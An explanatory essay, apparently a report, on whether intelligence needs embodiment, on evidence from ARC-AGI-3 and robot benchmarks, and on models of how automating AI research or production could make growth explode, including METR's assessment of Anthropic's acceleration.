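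Such internal models can be badly incomplete. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi routes in New York. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67 per cent. A taxi driver with an accurate mental map would have found a detour. Brooks's approach avoids roughly this kind of failure, because Herbert relied on what it sensed around it rather than on a stored map.

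Text and video also don't show the learner what happens when it acts, but simulated environments can. A program can push a virtual block, see where it goes and try again millions of times without breaking a robot. Simulators are poor at some things, such as cloth, and a program may learn habits that work only in the simulator. Despite these limits, a simulation gives the program control over what it sees, which the kittens in the baskets lacked.

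### Tests on a computer

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a test of this ability to learn by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. AI systems at first made almost no progress. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and that GPT-5.6 Sol, three months later, scored 7.8 per cent.

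GPT-6 Astra's September result depends on the test setup, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, every company's model plays through the same plain interface and keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other setup, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The rows show how much reasoning the testers allowed.

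| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

According to The Decoder, OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the standard setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, while ARC Prize defended a common interface as the fair way to compare companies. Human players remember their reasoning between moves, which is an argument for using an adapter that preserves it. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to manage in the standard setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent without it. The gap between the scores comes from memory, so a robot body would not close it.

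With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI learned to finish the games. The result is strong evidence that a system with no body can explore an unfamiliar place, form a theory of it and act on that theory. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they don't test whether such a system could cope when objects slip or sensors fail. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, says the test covers "a very specific part of AGI", which is solving new problems efficiently.

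Mathematics is further evidence that general intelligence may not need a body. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. According to OpenAI, as relayed by AGI Society, a more capable internal model generated the company's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is about moving fluids, but the model did not need to handle one to produce it. However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because people can write down everything relevant and a computer can check the answer. Not all of Astra's remaining weaknesses are physical. AGI Society lists a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of an ordinary computer.

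### Tests of physics and robots

Results on the physical world have been much worse, though the clearest ones date from 2025. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated videos in which objects either behaved normally or did something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen or passing through a solid wall. People almost always told the two apart, while the models did about as well as chance. Infants look longer at some impossible events of this kind, which suggests that they notice the violation. The results show that the models had missed basic regularities that were plentiful in their training videos, but not whether a body would have helped or whether they needed a better way of learning from video.

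In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the testing company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and asked them to help deliver butter. The models had to find the right package, notice when the recipient had moved, and wait until someone had taken the butter. They chose where to go and what to look at, while ordinary software controlled the wheels. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks. People steering the same robot through a similar interface averaged 95 per cent, so the hardware did not cause the models' low scores. A Google model trained for robotics did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

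Butter-Bench gives Brooks some support, since the models' competence in text did not carry over to a simple errand. But the models it tested are all more than a year old. On ARC-AGI-3, leading models without bodies went from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in about six months, even in the standard setup, so a low score in 2025 is poor evidence of a permanent limit. The people in the Butter-Bench experiment also had decades of practice at navigating buildings, and nobody knows how much of that skill a model could learn from video or simulation.

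*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta experiment co-authored by LeCun, comes closest to separating learning by watching from learning by acting. The researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video without a robot, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, so that it could learn how the arm's movements change a scene. The model could then plan movements for arms in two laboratories it had no data from. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent.

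These tasks were simple, and the researchers showed the model pictures of the result they wanted. Still, nearly all of its training came from watching, and the rest from recordings of robots that other people had operated. This result fits LeCun's position better than Brooks's. If it holds for harder tasks, developers will need some data from physical action to build a useful robot, but an AI system will not need to learn through a body of its own. It may not need the robot data at all for work whose actions and results are all on a computer, which includes much of AI research.

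## AI that speeds up AI research

Much of AI research consists of reading papers, writing code and studying the results of training runs, which software could increasingly do by itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how this would create a feedback loop, in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then builds better systems.

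A loop like this doesn't guarantee an explosion. Engineers have long used computers to design chips for better computers, yet computing power grew at a fairly steady rate for decades. An explosion can happen only if each round of improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

### The research equation

Many models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

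dA/dt = kL^a A^(1−b)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and k is how productive each of them is. The exponent a is at most 1 because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kL^a A^(−b). If b is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent unless more researchers join.

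With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing down. If their number rises at a steady rate, A eventually grows a/b times as fast as L. In the example a/b is 1.2, so if the number of researchers grew by 5 per cent a year, A would eventually grow by about 6 per cent a year.

Even without any feedback, AI could raise growth a great deal in this equation. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham imagines AGI that can replace any worker and runs on a stock of chips that doubles every year. Research labour then grows by 100 per cent a year instead of perhaps 5, and productivity growth is eventually 20 times faster. Some economists would object that ideas are getting harder to find. Cunningham replies that the evidence for this shows that the ratio of productivity growth to research growth is low but has not been falling.

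Growth in Cunningham's example is very fast, but it settles at a steady rate because the new researchers come from new chips. For growth to keep accelerating, the researchers' own discoveries have to enlarge the workforce. Ord shows how recent models build this in. They let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power can supply. If AI does all the research and C is the computing power available, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

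dA/dt = kC^a A^(1+a−b)

Making software more efficient now supplies more researchers, which adds a to the exponent, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which subtracts b. If a is greater than b, the exponent is above 1 and growth is super-exponential even if the number of chips stays fixed. The solution to this equation then also reaches infinity at a definite date. The loop is weaker while people still do part of the research, because the extra AI labour adds to only part of L.

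### How large the returns are

Past growth gives a rough estimate of a/b, which should equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which means efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research effort is harder to measure because it includes staff, their skill and the computing power for their experiments. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, a/b would be ln 3 / ln 2.5, or 1.2. If it grew fourfold, a/b would be 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

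*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives about even odds that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress. It gives odds of about 65 per cent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and 80 per cent for one in which AI produces more chips. These judgements come from people who work closely together, so they aren't independent estimates.

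The table shows how much a small difference in the returns changes the outcome. In each row, b is 0.5, computing power is fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months.

| a | a/b | Exponent on A | Time for ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 42 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 months | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 22 months | 1.5 months |

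In the bottom row, A reaches infinity after 45 months. In the top row, progress slows from the start, yet software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in three and a half years. How much AI will change this decade therefore depends on the initial speed as well as on whether a exceeds b. Davidson and Houlden model both, along with how far software is from the physical limits of efficiency. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year.

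The historical method works best when research effort and technology grow at steady rates, but an intelligence explosion would depart sharply from steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns under those conditions as an unsolved problem.

Another problem is that the equation treats better AI as more of the same labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Running a weak AI researcher on a thousandth of the computing power makes it more efficient, but does not let it do any tasks it couldn't do before.

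Ord notices the same gap and draws a more optimistic conclusion about AI progress. He calls the process in the equation a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. This holds if the systems can already do all the research. If they still depend on people to choose problems or judge results, a model that assumes full automation will overstate the speed-up.

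Studying one company at a time may also be a mistake. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the ratio of the strength of the feedback to how fast research gets harder. If the ratio is below 1, the effect of an improvement fades over successive rounds, as an epidemic fades when each patient infects fewer than one other person. But when companies learn from one another, the ratio for the whole industry can exceed 1 even if no single company's does. Published papers, departing employees and open models could spread improvements between companies.

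### Feedback through the whole economy

Davidson, an AI researcher at Forethought, worked with three economists on a model that connects the software loop to the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of feedback. In the technological kind, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when faster chips help people develop better software. In the economic kind, higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive when the two kinds together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

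The model's inputs are workers' share of national income, how quickly research gets harder in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI did about 8 per cent of the tasks that workers now do, long-run growth would double. At about 13 per cent, growth would become explosive.

These percentages assume that the same share of tasks is automated in every sector, including the production of ordinary goods and services. An AI company whose models write nearly all its code is not enough to pass the 13 per cent threshold, because hospitals and building firms would also have to automate that share of their tasks. Automating a task in hardware research, however, contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because chip research has historically run into diminishing returns more slowly than other research.

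The step from 8 to 13 per cent has such a large effect because each gain in output leads to further gains. If each extra dollar of output leads, through investment and research, to another 50 cents, those 50 cents lead to 25 more, and so on, for a total of 2 dollars. The total rises to 4 dollars if each dollar leads to another 75 cents, and it has no limit if each dollar leads to another full dollar.

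The low thresholds depend on an assumption about how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use a standard formula, Cobb–Douglas, in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. This number measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At 1, enough AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. If AI did 13 per cent of tasks and the amount of AI work grew a thousandfold while human work stayed the same, output would rise to 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5, times its old level. With a million times as much AI work, output would be about 6 times its old level, and it would have no upper limit as AI work kept growing.

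With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in AI work would raise output by about 15 per cent, and further increases would add almost nothing, because the 87 per cent of tasks that people still did would limit output. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that the limit rises as AI takes over new tasks, so growth could still explode if AI took them over quickly enough. In the same example, output could reach at most twice its old level when AI does half the tasks, and ten times when it does 90 per cent. The 13 per cent threshold therefore shows that the feedback could be strong under favourable conditions, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a warning level for today's economy.

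In a more dramatic simulation from the same paper, AI does all software research and just 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. This simulation also leaves out the bottlenecks. According to the researchers' summary, an economy only slightly past the threshold for explosive growth could take many decades to reach a singularity. One of the researchers, Anton Korinek, did this work at the University of Virginia. He now works at Anthropic and co-wrote its scenarios for 2030. Those scenarios cannot produce a singularity and give faster research only a small effect, so his two models should not be read as a single forecast.

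### How long each round takes

In all these equations, progress feeds back continuously. In practice, a research team has to build an improved system before it can use it to build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, by analogy with the time between a person catching a disease and passing it on.

He numbers the rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and asks when capability could go to infinity by a definite date. Two conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient:

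1. The generation times must shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
2. The improvements from all the rounds must add up to more than any finite number.

Exceeding one condition does not make up for falling short of the other. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, while rounds that each take half as long as the last shrink fast enough. The size of the improvements matters little, since adding 1 to A in every round is enough if the rounds shrink fast enough.

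Two of Ord's examples, with dates worked out here, show how little we learn about the near future from knowing whether a singularity will occur. In one, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the rounds don't shrink fast enough. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This does lead to a singularity, but only after about 101 years, and after 13 years A is only about 15.

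In Solomonoff's speed explosion, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. This meets both conditions, and speed reaches infinity at year 4. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't need to double with each generation. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds still shrink quickly enough for speed to reach infinity in a finite time, but they don't if it is only n times as fast.

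If no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip, the first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months. Every later doubling also takes three months, so growth settles at four doublings a year. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of the starting level, with a one-year minimum for comparison.

| Year | No minimum | Three-month minimum | One-year minimum |
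|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | no value | 512 | 16 |
| 10 | no value | 540 million | 512 |

Either minimum rules out the singularity, but they lead to very different outcomes by year 10. A three-month minimum allows four doublings a year, a 16-fold rise, which would be faster than any growth in the history of computing. With a one-year minimum, growth is only about twice as fast as the example's starting rate of one doubling every two years.

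Solomonoff's example also starts from the too optimistic assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of research. Chip-makers have needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace of doubling. In Jones's equation, b represents this fishing-out effect.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the tools and instructions around itself in seconds, but these account for only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would probably run out soon if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest chips could take decades. He thinks AI progress could plausibly speed up as machines replace people in the loop, continue for a time at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then level off as the systems approach some limit.

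He recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times. A few training dates are already public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The generation time may be longer than the month or two between these dates, because the company may have trained the models side by side, and the earlier models may have contributed little to the later ones.

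### Whether experiments need too much computing power

Most ideas in AI research fail, and researchers usually find this out by training a model and testing it. A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could think of more experiments than they could run. Many sceptics of a software explosion consider this the most serious obstacle, because copying AI researchers doesn't produce more chips.

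*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power used for research. Under this formula, ten times as much labour with the same compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast. To double the pace through labour alone, a company needs about 3.5 times as much labour.

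This makes the software loop harder to sustain. Suppose a/b is 1.2, estimated from years in which labour and computing power grew together. If AI then multiplies the labour while computing power stays fixed, the ratio falls to 55% of that value, or 0.66. For progress to keep accelerating, the original ratio would have to exceed about 1.8. But more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model of a given quality takes half as many chips, a company can run twice as many such experiments, and the effective supplies of labour and computing power rise together. In that case the ratio only has to exceed 1.

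The question then is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test ideas on models as large as the best current ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer it with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic estimate, labour could readily replace computing power. When they assumed that useful experiments grow along with the largest models, the two were complements, so a shortage of computing power would hold back research however much labour was available. The data did not show which assumption was correct.

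Greenblatt's formula falls between these results. It has an elasticity of 1, which Davidson and colleagues also assume for the whole economy, so extra labour always helps, but by less and less. A skilled AI researcher might also waste fewer experiments, and companies can keep buying chips. Neither point rules out a computing bottleneck, since judgement about experiments is hard to measure and new chips depend on factories and power supplies.

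### The speed-up inside Anthropic

The best measurement of the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

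METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

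Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's early models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its later progress look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

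The doubling is still more informative than employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls on Slack, an office messaging service, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If research labour had really become 12 times as productive with the same computing power, progress would have become almost four times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of judging such effects.

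Evidence that AI caused the speed-up is less direct. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half. The compute used to train the final model is different from the compute used for experiments, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute would double progress, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46 per cent.

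The split between computing power and labour depends on which we count first. Extra computing power alone would have raised progress by 37 per cent, leaving 63 per cent of the gain for labour. Tadepalli also infers partly from Anthropic's incentives that it had extra chips, and he had earlier shown that AI's help could explain the whole acceleration. His argument is a good reason to distrust the 80 per cent figure, but on that argument AI still has a large part in the speed-up. He thinks the argument also supports rules that limit computing power for research.

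Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published version, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The redactions are reasonable if the details would speed up a race, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgement and on Anthropic's choice of what to remove.

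The redactions matter most for claims about future progress. METR found no evidence that a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has no confidence in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that expects very rapid progress, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of those bottlenecks. METR's conclusion is the strongest published reply to the argument about scarce computing power, but the removal makes it among the hardest to verify.

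### What Anthropic's threshold measures

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

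In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

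By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic was not claiming that AI had already doubled the pace of research. Because the policy counts expected progress, the company can meet the threshold without establishing how much of the past year's acceleration came from AI.

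Even a confirmed doubling could be a one-time speed-up. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that models will soon make larger contributions on their own. Cotra considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, in which case a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single speed-up is not enough to show that the acceleration is compounding. Sceptics also have reason to be cautious, because the speed-up has already exceeded some informed forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

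## How replacing labour with machines could make growth explode

Growth could also accelerate without automated research if machines took over producing goods and services, including making more machines. Economists who model this possibility start with why growth is so steady now.

### Why growth is steady today

Investment can give an economy more machines but not more workers. If the workforce stays the same, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from a second oven but hardly anything from a twentieth. Economists often assume that output rises with capital to the power of one-third, which is roughly the share of income that goes to capital's owners. On that assumption, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 per cent.

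Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe the US economy in round numbers. Capital is worth 2.5 years of output. Each year the country invests 20 per cent of its output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out. Investment therefore adds 8 per cent to capital each year, and after subtracting wear, capital grows by 3 per cent.

If technology and the workforce stood still from now on, output would at first grow by 1 per cent a year, a third as fast as capital. Because capital would be growing faster than output, investing the same share of output would add a smaller percentage to capital each year. Growth would stop once capital was worth four years of output, because investing 20 per cent of output would then only replace what wore out. The economy would end up with twice as many machines and 26 per cent more output.

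Growth has continued because technology keeps making each worker more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that US income per person has risen by about 2.0 per cent a year since 1880, a period that includes the arrival of electricity, semiconductors and the internet.

### When machines do every task

If machines can do every task, a shortage of workers no longer limits output, and twice as many machines produce twice as much:

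Y = BK

Y is output, K is capital, and B is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year. Y grows at the growth rate of B plus the growth rate of K. If the economy invests a share s of its output, it adds sBK to its capital each year, while a fraction d of the capital wears out. Capital therefore grows at the rate sB − d, which gives

growth of Y = growth of B + sB − d

If capital is worth 2.5 years of output, B is 0.4. With investment at 20 per cent of output, depreciation at 5 per cent a year and B constant, the economy grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. The US economy already grows at that rate in Jones and Tonetti's numbers, which combine 2 per cent growth per person with 1 per cent population growth. Full automation would let growth continue for ever without new inventions or extra workers, but growth would not be explosive.

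If the machines improve so that B rises by 3.6 per cent a year, growth starts at 3.6 + 8 − 5, or 6.6 per cent. After 20 years B has doubled to about 0.82, so investment adds 16.4 per cent to capital each year instead of 8, and growth is about 15 per cent. The table starts at full automation and uses continuous compounding.

| Years after full automation | Growth, B constant | Output, B constant | Growth, B rising 3.6% a year | Output, B rising 3.6% a year |
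|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 6.6% | 1 |
| 10 | 3% | 1.3 times | 10% | 2.3 times |
| 20 | 3% | 1.8 times | 15% | 7.9 times |
| 30 | 3% | 2.5 times | 22% | 49 times |
| 40 | 3% | 3.3 times | 32% | 730 times |

Nearly all of the acceleration therefore comes from machines that keep getting better, and full automation alone is not enough. Even with improving machines, growth takes almost four decades to reach 30 per cent. If B rises at a steady rate, the growth rate of output rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as in Ord's A log A example. A mathematical singularity would require B's growth rate to keep rising, perhaps because the machines also did the research.

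An economy could also start with more productive machines or invest more. Investing 40 per cent of output instead of 20, with B constant at 0.4, gives growth of 11 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent with investment at the ordinary 20 per cent would require a constant B of 1.75, so machines would have to produce output equal to their own value in less than seven months.

The rate of 3.6 per cent is only illustrative. It is Jones and Tonetti's minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved at their tasks than workers have at theirs in US private business since 1950. The estimate depends on how quickly businesses automated their tasks, which the economists measured by asking ChatGPT. If the true pace was half that, the minimum falls to 0.1 per cent.

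Jones and Tonetti find that B, the productivity of capital across the whole economy, has if anything fallen so far. They attribute this to automation spreading the existing capital over more tasks, which cancels out the improvement in the machines. Once every task was automated, this spreading would stop and better machines would start to raise B. This plausibly explains why the future could differ from the past, but it also means that nobody has yet observed the process that would drive the explosion.

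### What different models assume

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023), reviews many models of this kind. They assume that machines become close enough substitutes for workers to drive growth by themselves, which requires an elasticity of substitution above 1. They conclude that automating production would then raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. The effects of automating research alone are less certain. In most of the cases they consider, workers' share of income falls towards zero, but wages could rise or fall, because a tiny share of an enormous output may still be more than workers earn now.

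They also argue that full automation would eventually arrive even if AI progress slowed. If someone can build a machine that does a worker's job at a fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make the machine cheaper than the worker.

A common objection is that land and other natural resources would soon limit growth. Trammell and Korinek reply that resources earn less than 5 per cent of income. If machines did all the work and resources kept a 5 per cent share, doubling the number of machines would still raise output by 93 per cent. Long-run growth would be 20 times the growth rate of technology, compared with 1.5 times now. With technology improving by 1.2 per cent a year, roughly the US rate since 1950, growth would rise from 1.8 to 24 per cent a year.

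This result describes long-run growth. If capital, investment and depreciation start at the values in the earlier example, growth in this economy begins at about 4 per cent and takes more than 60 years to reach 10 per cent. A model can therefore predict that growth will eventually explode without supporting a forecast of explosive growth in the 2030s.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) tried to judge how likely explosive growth is, which they defined as world output rising at least 30 per cent above its previous peak in a year. Their main argument assumes that AI can replace people in research as well as in production, which creates the same feedback as in the model by Davidson and colleagues. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, growth accelerates even if doubling all the machines, without new ideas, would raise output by only about 60 per cent.

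Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that cheap digital workers could make growth explode without new technology. They use an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which at 2023 prices means about 15,000 dollars of computing per digital worker. At that cost, an economy that invests 20 per cent of its output could grow by 30 per cent a year. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, which is within the range of estimates, the same formula requires the economy to invest everything it produces. They expect falling hardware prices to reduce the investment needed, but they leave out the cost of robots, which would increase it.

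They add that automating most tasks could cause a burst of growth even if people still did the rest. In one of their examples, people keep a tenth of the tasks and output rises a hundredfold. That would count as explosive only if it happened within about 18 years, because over a longer period growth would average less than 30 per cent a year.

After considering nine counterarguments, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, lists regulation, automation that takes a century or more, and the difficulty of controlling AI systems as the strongest objections. Even odds by 2100 are high for an unprecedented event, but they are much weaker support than the singularity forecast needs, since it depends on that growth happening within about ten years.

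*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which more capital means more production and more data, and the data lets machines take over tasks that once needed people. In this model, more data or more capital alone gives only finite growth, but the two together can send output to infinity by a definite date. Machines and workers can begin as complements, so the model doesn't need to assume that machines are good substitutes for people from the start.

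### GATE and the RAND simulations

Most of the models above consist of a few equations. The research group Epoch AI built a much larger one, *GATE* (2025), which users can run with their own assumptions. In it, investment buys computing power and better chips and software, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. A single imaginary planner chooses how much to invest, so companies don't compete. The planner also knows in advance how the technology will turn out, unless the user switches on an option for uncertainty.

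GATE's most important assumption is that enough computing power can automate any task. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model also assumes software alone can perfectly replace workers in physical jobs, though many of those jobs would need robots. In the model, growth during automation is between 6 and 60 per cent a year, or 2 to 20 times the recent world average of 3 per cent. Epoch AI warns against treating these numbers as precise predictions.

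*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the GATE model can pass 20 per cent when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, and passes 30 per cent when AI can do between 50 and 70 per cent. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They also ran a version with uncertain investors, companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers who never find other tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and became explosive at around full automation.

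The results for investment are harder to believe. The planner would have spent 25 trillion dollars on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the 500 billion dollars announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they can't fully explain the gap. Part of the explanation is probably that software can't do physical work without robots. It would therefore replace much less of the labour that the world pays roughly 50 trillion dollars a year for, so real investors have less to gain than the planner does.

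GATE also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, and including it would make growth faster. According to Epoch AI, growth often levels off after full automation in models that rely only on accumulating machines and digital workers. Growth also levels off in the Y = BK economy when B stops rising.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, compares two futures in which AI keeps improving. In one, AI remains a set of tools that help people work, and in the other it becomes agents that do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Sytsma ran many simulations from 2025 to 2045 with different values for the uncertain quantities. The economy with agents grew faster than the one with tools by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median comparison. Its output in 2045 was about 3.6 times as large.

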